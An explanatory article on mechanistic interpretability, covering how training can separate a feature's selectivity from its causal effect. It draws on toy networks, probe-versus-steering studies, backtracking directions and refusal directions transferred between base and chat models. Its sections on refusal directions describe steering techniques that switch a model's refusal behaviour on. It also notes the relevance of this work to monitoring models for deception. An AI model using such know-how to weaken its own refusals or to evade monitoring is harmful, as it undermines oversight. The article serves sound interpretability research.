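# How training can change a feature's effect without changing what activates it, and the reverse

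## What activates a feature and what it causes

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from these activations and from the weights, the learned numbers used to compute them. Much of the work is finding features. A feature is a part of the activations that corresponds to something a person could name, such as the French language or a request for something harmful. It is sometimes a single neuron, but more often a pattern across many neurons.

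Researchers can identify a feature by looking at which inputs activate it, or by switching it on and off and watching what happens to the output. Everyday usage combines the two, so people expect a "refusal feature" both to be active on requests that the model refuses and to make the model refuse them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature by both, requiring that its activation predict a concept and causally influence it.

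The weights before a feature determine when it is active, and the weights after it determine its effect. Training can change either set, so a feature's activation and effect don't necessarily change together. Developers train language models in stages. A long first stage produces a base model, which only predicts text. Later stages turn it into a chat model, which follows instructions as an assistant, and sometimes into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A checkpoint is the saved weights at one point in this process. Between two checkpoints, a feature can stay active on the same inputs but have a different effect, or it can keep its effect but become active on different inputs. Either case is a divergence. Divergence matters to anyone who labels a feature in one checkpoint and relies on the label in another, whether to monitor a model for deception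 or to argue that further training removed a goal.

### Directions in the residual stream

Most of the evidence on language models concerns transformers, the dominant architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. The now standard description of the stream as a channel shared by all the layers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it back, so the vector entering any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

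A direction is a vector d in the same space, which researchers usually take to stand for one concept. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which the projection of the activations on d measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding d to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that fails in some settings. It also combines two properties that training can separate.

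The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Another way is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that detects a concept from the activations, and use its weights as the direction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

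A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled prompts. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature has a detecting part in the encoder, which computes how active the feature is, and a writing part in the decoder, which is the vector the feature contributes to the sum.

Researchers can test what a feature does with two interventions. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, for example by setting a sparse-autoencoder feature to zero, and runs the rest of the network without it.

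Let h(x) be the activation that input x produces at some layer. The selectivity of a direction d is how the projection d·h(x) varies across inputs. It depends on everything between the input and the layer, and a researcher can measure it by observing the network without intervening. The causal effect of d is the change in behaviour when a researcher replaces h(x) with h(x) + αd for some strength α. Behaviour here means any measurable property of the output, such as the probability of a certain next word or the share of requests that the model refuses. The causal effect depends on everything between the layer and the output, and measuring it requires an intervention.

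A feature's causal effect in a real network is seldom a single number, because later layers are nonlinear and respond differently in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features of Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's scores for possible next words changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features connected with copying or rule-following mostly had scattered effects, as expected if the word to be copied changes from prompt to prompt. A claim about a feature's effect therefore needs to specify the prompts and the strength of the intervention.

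### A toy network

A network small enough to work by hand shows how the two properties separate. Let the activation h have two entries, and let the output be the single number w·h, with w = (2, 0). There are two possible inputs, A and B. The upstream weights turn A into h = (1, 0) and B into h = (0, 1). The direction of interest is d = (1, 0). Its projection is 1 on A and 0 on B, so it responds to A. Adding d to the activation changes the output by

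w·(h + d) − w·h = w·d = 2.

Suppose training then changes w to (−1, 3) but leaves the upstream weights unchanged. A still produces (1, 0), and d responds to A as before. But w·d is now (−1)(1) + (3)(0) = −1, so adding d lowers the output by 1, where it used to raise it by 2. A researcher who compared only the activations of the two checkpoints would miss this change.

Now let w be (2, 0) again, and let training change the upstream weights instead, so that A produces (0, 1) and B produces (1, 0). Adding d still has an effect of +2, but the projection on d is now 0 on A and 1 on B, so a different input activates the direction. This time, a researcher who only steers and never looks at what activates the direction would report no change.

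The output on A falls from 2 to −1 after the first kind of training and from 2 to 0 after the second. We cannot tell from these numbers alone whether A no longer activates d or d no longer has its old effect.

Each property can stay the same or change, so d has four possible outcomes. The toy network can produce all four from the same starting point.

| | Causal effect kept | Causal effect changed |
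|---|---|---|
| **Selectivity kept** | w moves to (2, 5). d responds to A; effect +2 | w moves to (−1, 3). d responds to A; effect −1 |
| **Selectivity changed** | Upstream weights swap A and B. d responds to B; effect +2 | Upstream weights swap A and B, and w moves to (0, 2). d responds to B; effect 0 |

A feature's activation and effect diverge in the upper right and lower left cells, where training changes one but not the other. The upper right includes a direction that makes a model backtrack only after reasoning training. The lower left includes toxicity neurons that stop firing while their value vectors (the weights by which they write to the residual stream) stay much the same.

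The remaining cells can mislead too. In the upper left, d keeps both its properties, but the network's output on B has gone from 0 to 5, so a feature can stay the same while the model changes. In the lower right, d has lost both its old input and its old effect, but the network still gives 2 on A and 0 on B, as it did at the start, because training has moved both the input and the effect from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Someone who followed d would wrongly conclude that the network had lost an ability.

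### What "the same direction" can mean

The lower right cell shows that the phrase "the same direction in both checkpoints" is ambiguous. It can mean that the vector is the same, that the same upstream computation writes to it, or that the same downstream computation reads it.

It is easiest to check whether a feature's vector has stayed the same, because this only requires computing the cosine between two vectors, but the result establishes the least on its own. The axes of the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every layer to match, and get a network that behaves identically but represents every concept with a new vector. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, starts from the weights of the earlier checkpoint, which is a reason to expect most of the coordinates to survive. But Barez and colleagues note that some directions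 rotate during fine-tuning, and that current methods for comparing checkpoints cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

A feature is the same upstream when the same computation makes it active, and this can hold while its vector changes. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows sparse-autoencoder features through the first, text-predicting stage of training in two small open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. What a feature fires on is largely settled by step 1,000 of 143,000, but its vector (the decoder direction) is still close to random at that point and takes shape later.

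Downstream sameness concerns the parts of the network that read the direction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and each neuron as writing to the stream through one fixed linear map and reading from it through another. Two components are connected when the subspace one writes into aligns with the subspace the other reads far more closely than chance would predict. A direction's direct effect therefore depends on which readers it overlaps with, and training can change a reader without changing any writer. The toy network has a single reader, w.

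Transfer experiments can test what activates a feature or what it causes, depending on how the researcher uses the direction. Forward transfer applies a direction found in the earlier checkpoint to the later one, and backward transfer does the reverse. If steering the later checkpoint with the old vector produces the old effect, the later network still responds to that vector much as the earlier one did. If an old probe still classifies correctly, the later network still encodes the relevant information along that direction. Success in one of these experiments doesn't show that the other would succeed.

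### Detectors and drivers inside one model

Even without further training, what activates a feature can differ from what it causes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "output feature" for a feature whose effect on the output is easy to explain. Its example was a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the inputs that activate it have no simple description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used steering to test the usual automatic descriptions of features, which a program writes from activating inputs, and found that they fail to capture what the features do to the output.

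In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this distinction with two scores. They randomly sampled 100 features per layer from sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for a total of 2,600 features in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. For each feature, they first multiplied its decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words. This step, known as the logit lens, gives the 20 tokens that the vector most directly promotes, and both scores use that list.

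The input score uses 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly. It is the fraction of these sentences in which the token with the highest activation appears on the feature's list. A score near 1 means that the feature fires most strongly on the tokens its decoder vector promotes.

The output score comes from an intervention. The model receives the neutral prompt "In my experience," and the researchers boost the feature, adding ten times the largest feature activation found on that prompt. They then take the list token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

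(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.

The score is this quantity minus the same quantity for the unboosted model. It is high when the boost makes the model likely to produce a word from the list.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, which also shows a limit of the method. The input score measures selectivity only for features whose activating words match their own logit-lens list, so a feature that responds selectively to an abstract property of a sentence can score zero. The output score also counts only effects on the listed words.

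Two features of Gemma 2 2B show this contrast. Feature 9508 in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", and various spellings of that word top its list. Its input score is 0.822 and its output score is 0.000005. When the researchers steered with it on the opening "She saw a", low and medium strengths had no visible effect, and a high strength made the model repeat the word "school". Feature 8827 in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

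Steering with the "primary" feature makes the model repeat "school" because the later layers respond as though the word "primary" had just occurred, and they supply the word that often follows it. The feature has an effect, but not the one its label suggests. A few features score high on both measures and behave similarly. One with "contact" at the top of its list has an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, and steering with it fills the text with "lenses".

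Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 with no selection and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores above 0.9. Dropping features at random brought no significant gain. Picking late layers did not account for all of the improvement, because among late-layer features alone the average still rose from about 0.8 to the same range.

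They also ran AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods on which sparse autoencoders had done badly, and the two- to threefold improvement in their abstract comes from those results. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In the instruction-tuned 9B model, selected features scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, against 0.191 and 0.140 in the benchmark's original report. But the team's own run without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387. Compared with that run, selection multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

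Directions that researchers find from labelled examples show the same gap. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They built a continuous series of directions, with a classifier tuned for detection near one end and the plain difference of means at the other, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. At the layer they chose in advance, the best detector was never the best direction for steering. When they swept over layers, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best detector was. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means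 did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, but directions between the two steered better than either.

A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first entry of h, while an unrelated source of variation adds the same random amount n to both entries. With the concept present, h = (1 + n, n). The best detector is (1, −1), because it subtracts the noise and leaves exactly 1. But the concept changes h only along (1, 0), so steering with (1, −1) also lowers an entry that the concept doesn't change.

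Many different vectors can therefore detect one concept, and their effects may differ. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found two almost perpendicular directions in Gemma 2 2B that each separated questions about invented places and facts from questions about real ones nearly perfectly, on a set of 100 questions. Adding one of them, the difference-of-means direction, made the model refuse less and invent more, the opposite of what its success as a detector might suggest. But for the choice between plain JSON and JSON inside code formatting, the same team found one vector that both detected the format and switched it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a partial remedy for the general case. A probe confined to the 128 directions with the greatest influence on later layers steered much better than an ordinary probe, while its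 median accuracy as a detector fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, under broad conditions, better statistics on activations would not reveal what a feature causes. Ordinary inputs show how the later layers respond only to the kinds of variation those inputs produce. If steering changes the activations in other ways, no correlation or probe computed from the observed activations and outputs can determine the size of the effect, or even its sign. In the toy network, suppose every observed input produces an activation whose second entry is 0. Then w = (2, 0) and w = (2, 5) give the same output on all of those inputs, but adding (0, 1) to the activation changes the output by 0 with the first w and by 5 with the second.

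How often this problem arises in practice depends partly on the amount of data. Each group in the evaluation had at most eleven prompts, so nearly any steering vector pointed outside the observed range. Still, the practical failures were large. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, a linear probe correctly predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activations and requires access to the weights, were correct in 91 to 97 per cent. In one example, selected after the fact, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical association with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

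If a feature's activations match before and after training, that is evidence that training didn't change what activates it. Finding out whether its causal effect changed requires intervening on the feature in both checkpoints.

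## A direction that triggers backtracking only after reasoning training

Reasoning models often stop partway through a problem, write "Wait" or "Hmm", and recheck their work or try another approach. Researchers call this backtracking, and base models rarely do it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction that makes a reasoning model backtrack but has no such effect in the base model it was trained from. Yet they could compute this direction from the base model's own activations. If the direction represents the same thing in both models, reasoning training changed its effect without changing what activates it.

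The base model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

### Finding the direction

An earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), had already used steering to make distilled reasoning models backtrack more or less. Ward and colleagues extended its method. They generated 300 prompts, collected the reasoning model's answers, and had GPT-4o label the sentences where the model backtracked. They then ran both models over these same texts and recorded the residual stream at layer 10 of 32. For each model they computed

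v = (mean activation shortly before backtracking) − (mean activation over all sampled positions).

The base model computes activations for any text it receives, including this text, which it didn't write. Its activations shortly before a "Wait" can differ from those elsewhere in the text, even though the model would be unlikely to write that "Wait" itself.

"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence starts, usually around the beginning of the previous sentence. The team chose this window by trying many offsets and strengths in the reasoning model, and vectors taken from it steered better than vectors taken from the backtracking sentence itself. Because the window ends before the backtracking sentence starts, the vector can't simply represent that sentence's opening "Wait".

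They added the vector from each model to both models during generation and measured what share of the words were "wait" or "hmm". Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack, about equally well, but neither made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues tested whether any large disturbance makes a reasoning model write "Wait". They compared the backtracking vector with random noise, the model's mean activation, a scaled-up copy of the current activation, and vectors from two other kinds of reasoning step, deduction and setting up the problem. The backtracking vector raised the count of "Wait" clearly more than any of these five. Noise also raised it somewhat, and the noisy text stayed coherent. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ward and colleagues call the noise effect small next to the vector's, and they have no explanation for it.

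They also used the logit lens to test whether the vector directly promotes words such as "wait" and "but". The base-derived vector from layer 10 doesn't promote them, while vectors from later layers do but steer less well. The layer-10 vector must therefore work through computations in later layers, which training could have changed.

### Same concept, new use?

Ward and colleagues conclude that both models represent some abstract concept that comes before backtracking, and that only the reasoning model uses it to backtrack. The evidence for these two claims differs in strength.

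Adding the same vector to the base model and the reasoning model produces different behaviour, which is direct evidence that training changed how the direction is used. But a word count can miss an effect that starts from a very low probability. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the log-odds of "Wait" in both models. If the reasoning model's probability of writing "Wait" at some point is 2 per cent, it rises to 29 per cent. If the base model's is 0.001 per cent, it rises to 0.02 per cent, and the word still almost never appears. Both models would then respond to the vector in the same way, and training would only have made "Wait" more likely in general. Comparing how much the vector changes the log-odds of "Wait" in each model, at the same points in the same text, would distinguish this from a real change in how the later layers respond.

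The part about the concept rests mostly on the cosine between the base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors, which is about 0.74. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of this model's residual stream, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the resemblance isn't chance. The vectors still differ by an angle of about 42 degrees, and if both have length 1, each has a component of length 0.67 at right angles to the other. We should also expect some resemblance, because both vectors come from the same positions in the same texts, and one network started from the other's weights. The cosine between the two models' deduction vectors would be a useful baseline. If that were also 0.74, the similarity would be little evidence about backtracking in particular.

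The cosine does say something exact about selectivity. Call the two vectors v_B (base) and v_R (reasoning). By construction, v_R is the shift in the reasoning model's average activation before backtracking. The projection of that shift on the base-derived direction is

v_B · v_R / |v_B| = 0.74 |v_R|.

Just before backtracking, the average activation in both models moves the same way along the direction derived from the base model, but individual activations can still overlap heavily with those at other points.

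When Ward and colleagues used the base-derived direction as a probe, they found it active across most of the text, with no clear relation to backtracking. The model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive and sometimes didn't when it was active. Steering with the direction also worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking, unlike refusal, which a single direction can largely control in many chat models. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) is consistent with this. It scored 32,768 features by their contribution to the word "wait" in the same reasoning model, and studied both those that promote the word and those that suppress it.

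The best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering, so the weak probing result doesn't count against the causal one, but it does make the label doubtful. Nobody can say which inputs the direction responds to, so it is hard to show that they stay the same after training. In their post, the team say that they don't know what the direction represents, or whether it represents any single concept, and that their tests of "uncertainty" were inconclusive.

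Later work makes it more plausible that the direction represents something close to uncertainty. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Whenever a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a confidence direction as the difference of means between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. For comparison, they built a second direction from final answers and answers that the model later reconsidered.

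Going from negative to positive steering with the confidence direction changed the probability that the next word was a backtracking word by 0.59 to 0.74, depending on the model. The second direction, which was built for this purpose, changed it by 0.56 to 0.81. But the second direction moved stated confidence by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction.

Stated confidence also only weakly predicted whether the model would stop at an answer, with a correlation of 0.15 when the data allowed at most 0.59. Ward and colleagues also found a weak predictor with a strong effect. But Cheng and colleagues ran these tests on reasoning models, so the results don't establish that a base model represents confidence in the same way, or that the Llama direction is a confidence direction.

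### What the word count measures

The steering experiments measure backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", and Ward and colleagues checked this keyword method against other judges. GPT-4o agreed with 63 per cent of the method's picks in unsteered text and 48 per cent at the strongest steering they checked. By GPT-4o's judgments, true backtracking rose only about three-quarters as much as the keyword count, which would make the effect smaller but not remove it. GPT-4o isn't a perfect standard either. When the researchers judged sentences themselves, they accepted about 83 per cent of the keyword method's picks, and they found that GPT-4o sometimes labelled real backtracking as "uncertainty estimation".

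A larger worry is that the base model might reconsider its work in words that a count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives such an example of spontaneous reflection in a pretrained model from the Qwen2.5 family, where one step of the solution begins with "Reconsider".

In the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, 84 to 89 per cent of the reasoning traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed five to nine times on average. Much of what follows a "Wait" is therefore rechecking rather than a change of mind.

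Ward and colleagues concede most of these points. They say that they studied a single reasoning model, that the direction is active almost everywhere and is only one component of the mechanism, that noise has an effect they can't explain, and that high-precision work would need a better measure than keywords. They offer the result as an existence proof. Their least supported step is taking the cosine of 0.74 as a sign that the two vectors capture the same representation, rather than as a weakness.

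### Can a base model already backtrack?

Two of the same researchers, Constantin Venhoff and Neel Nanda, then worked on a paper with a different emphasis. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* that base models can already carry out the individual steps of reasoning, including backtracking, and that training mainly teaches them when to use those steps.

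The researchers sorted sentences from reasoning models' traces into ten to twenty kinds of step. For each kind, they trained a steering vector to make the base model assign high probability to the reasoning model's sentences of that kind. They also trained a general "bias" vector on whole traces. Then they let the base model solve problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. An autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations identified the kind of step that should come next, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model.

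The best result came from steering the base model Qwen2.5-32B with guidance from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct final answers. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 63.4 per cent without steering and 84.4 per cent with it, while the reasoning model scored 86.4 per cent. Steering about 12 per cent of the tokens closed 91 per cent of the gap between the two models.

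Timing accounts for less of the gain than the paper's title suggests. The bias vector alone brought the base model to 76.8 per cent, nearly two-thirds of the total gain. Applying the right vectors at random moments gave 77.8 per cent, so correct timing added 6.6 points. The reasoning model also affected how strongly the base model was steered, because at each steered position the researchers tried several strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability.

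The results for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled descendant, the pair that Ward and colleagues used, were much weaker. In the first version of the paper, steering closed 56 per cent of the gap on grade-school problems but only 3.5 per cent on MATH500. In a 2026 version, which covers nine pairs of models, the share of the gap closed for this pair ranged from −5.5 to 1.2 per cent. Across all nine, steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap to reasoning models trained by RL, but about 11 per cent for distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues caution that the low figure for distillation may reflect the limits of their method for finding vectors. It could also mean that distillation adds abilities the base model lacked, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

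*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* provides further evidence that base models have unused reasoning ability, without relying on classifying steps. It trained one added vector per layer in four base models and left all their original weights unchanged. On two sets of mathematics problems, this matched and sometimes beat the accuracy of fully fine-tuned versions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors of this sort often keep part of their benefit when added to a closely related model, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves many of the later layers' responses in place.

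Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, changed a model's words instead of its activations. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but wherever its most likely next token differed from its RL-trained version's, they substituted the trained model's choice. This affected about 4 per cent of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the trained model. The base model could evidently continue well from the trained model's choices, but inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't give the same benefit.

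In their experiment, forcing a base model to begin with the single word "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the accuracy gain from RL. An intervention that makes a base model more accurate may therefore not have made it backtrack.

This matters for the result that looks most like a counterexample to Ward and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for reflection and used it to steer pretrained Qwen2.5 models. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 44.8 to 56.8 per cent on MATH500, and its answers doubled in length. But accuracy and length were the measures here, where Ward and colleagues counted backtracking words. The intervention differed too. Instead of adding a fixed vector, Zhu and colleagues replaced h with

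h + αv(h·v),

which pushes along v where the projection is already positive and against v where it is negative. This exaggerates variation that the model already has. A fixed vector pushes every activation the same way, whatever the context.

### Whether the results conflict

The experiments are compatible. Ward and colleagues showed that one particular direction fails to make one base model write "Wait". The later papers showed that some vector, usually one trained for the purpose, can make various base models reason better. The two teams had one pair of models in common, and steering the base model in that pair achieved almost nothing in either set of experiments.

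The interpretations are harder to reconcile at first sight. If training teaches only when to backtrack, the direction that produces backtracking should keep its effect and become active in new places. Ward and colleagues describe a direction that stays active in the same places and gains an effect. But these could be two directions on either side of one new connection. Let c be the strength of the concept that Ward and colleagues' direction tracks, and let a be the activation of another direction that makes any network start a new attempt. Suppose that

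a = g·c,

and that training raises g from 0 to 1. Adding to c then does nothing in the base model and causes backtracking in the reasoning model. Adding to a causes backtracking in both, but only in the reasoning model does the concept activate it. A researcher studying c would report a new use for an old concept, and a researcher studying a would report an old ability with new timing.

Training may also change more than one connection. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model in which the activations switch between a few recurring states from sentence to sentence. The chance of staying in the same state was 0.70 in base Llama and 0.82 in its distilled descendant. If longer-lasting states help make a reasoning model persist with a new attempt, no single link between two directions would account for the whole change.

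The simple account makes a prediction that researchers could test on the Llama pair. Base models reflect more when the preceding text leads up to it. Zhu and colleagues found reflection in 0.6 per cent of a pretrained Qwen model's own solutions, but in 18.6 per cent of cases when they gave it a reasoning model's text up to just before a "wait". Researchers could give base Llama the same kind of text and then add Ward and colleagues' vector. If g is 0 in the base model, the probability of "Wait" should not change. If the log-odds of "Wait" rise as much as they do in the reasoning model, the direction already had its effect before reasoning training, but the effect could not show in the text the base model writes on its own.

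## Moving refusal and truthfulness directions between base and chat models

Researchers understand refusal much better than backtracking. In 2024, a team studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model largely controls whether it refuses. They computed this direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests too.

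The team also ran base models on harmful and harmless instructions and compared the activations with the chat model's direction. The activations aligned with the direction only on harmful instructions, so its selectivity came before chat training. Its causal effect may have come only with chat training, which could have connected an existing signal for harmful requests to a new behaviour, as Ward and colleagues later proposed for backtracking. Adding the direction to a base model would test this.

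Later work shows that the difference of means is one of many vectors that make a chat model refuse. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each cone contains every sum of a few perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more, and each direction inside it strengthens refusal.

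### Adding the chat model's direction to the base model

Later in 2024, another team ran the backward-transfer experiment on three base models and the chat models fine-tuned from them. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and the chat model for LLaMA 1 was Vicuna 7B.

Each model received 100 harmful requests before any steering. An answer counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The chat models refused 90 per cent of the requests on average, compared with 48 per cent for the base models.

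A base model only continues text, but a refusal is a plausible continuation when the text shows an assistant receiving a harmful request. How often the model refuses depends heavily on how the prompt sets up the conversation. Qwen's base model worked with the chat model's format, while Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the team changed the format slightly. The team also left out Vicuna's usual introductory text, which describes a helpful assistant, so that it could not lead base LLaMA to refuse. They advise against reading much into the precise figure of 48 per cent.

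They then computed refusal directions from 32 pairs of instructions, separately in each base model and each chat model, and added them to the base model at every token. This raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 per cent. Directions from the chat and base models gave slightly different wording but similar results.

The vector also made the base models refuse harmless requests. This is stronger evidence of its effect, because a base model that already refuses half of all harmful requests may need only slight steering to refuse the rest, while its refusal of a harmless request must come almost entirely from the vector.

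For Gemma and Qwen, the team concluded that chat training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has. If the chat direction also responds selectively to harmful prompts in these base models, as it did in the earlier work, chat training preserved both its selectivity and its causal effect. Chat models could still refuse more often because harmful prompts activate the direction more strongly, or because something else in the network changed.

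Overall, the directions transferred less well between LLaMA 1 and its chat version, Vicuna, than in the other two pairs. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences, whereas Vicuna gives long moral explanations. Steering could still make the base model refuse, but steering with its own direction often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claimed not to understand the request or not to know how to carry it out. One of the researchers suspects that base models learn this from the many people online who write that they would like to help but don't know how.

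### Whether the base models had seen chatbots

Readers of these results soon objected that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are not base models in the old sense. Both came out after ChatGPT, when the web already contained many chatbot refusals. Qwen's developers say they added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to the pre-training data of Qwen2, the next generation, and they may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found some refusal in pretrained Qwen models and took it as a sign that they were at least partially aligned before release. A refusal direction that works in such a model may have come from text written by other chat models.

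The reply to this objection relies on LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. LLaMA 1 refused about as often as the average of the three base models, and one critic withdrew the strong form of the objection after considering it. A member of the team also tried Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset. Pythia refused 13 per cent of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format and all of them when the prompt began with Vicuna's introductory text, although many of these refusals were of the incompetent kind.

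LLaMA 1's refusals show that a model can learn to refuse without reading ChatGPT's output, but not whether chat models reuse what such a model learned. Of the three base models, LLaMA 1 has the refusals and directions that least resemble its chat version's. Transfer was clean only in the other two pairs, whose base models may have read ChatGPT's output. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model and sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its age may not explain the difference.

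### Adding the base model's direction to the chat model

If the base and chat models share one refusal mechanism, a refusal direction from the base model should also work in the chat model. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) looked at this transfer from base to chat in Llama 2. In 2025, researchers found that it mostly failed in newer models.

For each model, they built a direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, keeping the layer and token position that worked best in that model. They then added a direction while a model answered 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that opened with a refusal.

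| Model being steered | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1 | 59 | 59 (its own) |
| Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 75 | 9 |

To make a chat model, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and often follow it with training on preferences between answers. The base direction worked well in the supervised model but hardly at all in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished chat model. The researchers suggest that the supervised model is unusually prone to refuse, and that preference training may have reduced this tendency.

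But the supervised model and the Instruct model were trained separately from the same base model, so the first is not an earlier checkpoint of the second. The supervised model was trained on the Tülu dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, while Meta trained the Instruct model with its own data and methods. The drop from 85 to 8 per cent therefore can't show what preference training did, because the rest of the training differed too.

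The supervised model's refusal direction made the Instruct model refuse 98 per cent of harmless prompts, almost as many as the Instruct model's own direction did. Different developers trained the two models separately from the same base model, yet the refusal directions were nearly interchangeable. The most likely reason is that both training runs built on something in the base model. If so, the supervised model's direction should also make base Llama refuse, as the chat models' directions did in base Gemma and Qwen.

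Successive checkpoints of one model show a similar pattern in the later stages. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and three later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, while the other four checkpoints refused nearly all of them. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, the refusal directions were closely aligned with the final checkpoint's at every layer, so most of the change in OLMo had happened by the end of that stage. Labunets warns that the stages also differ in data and length of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage.

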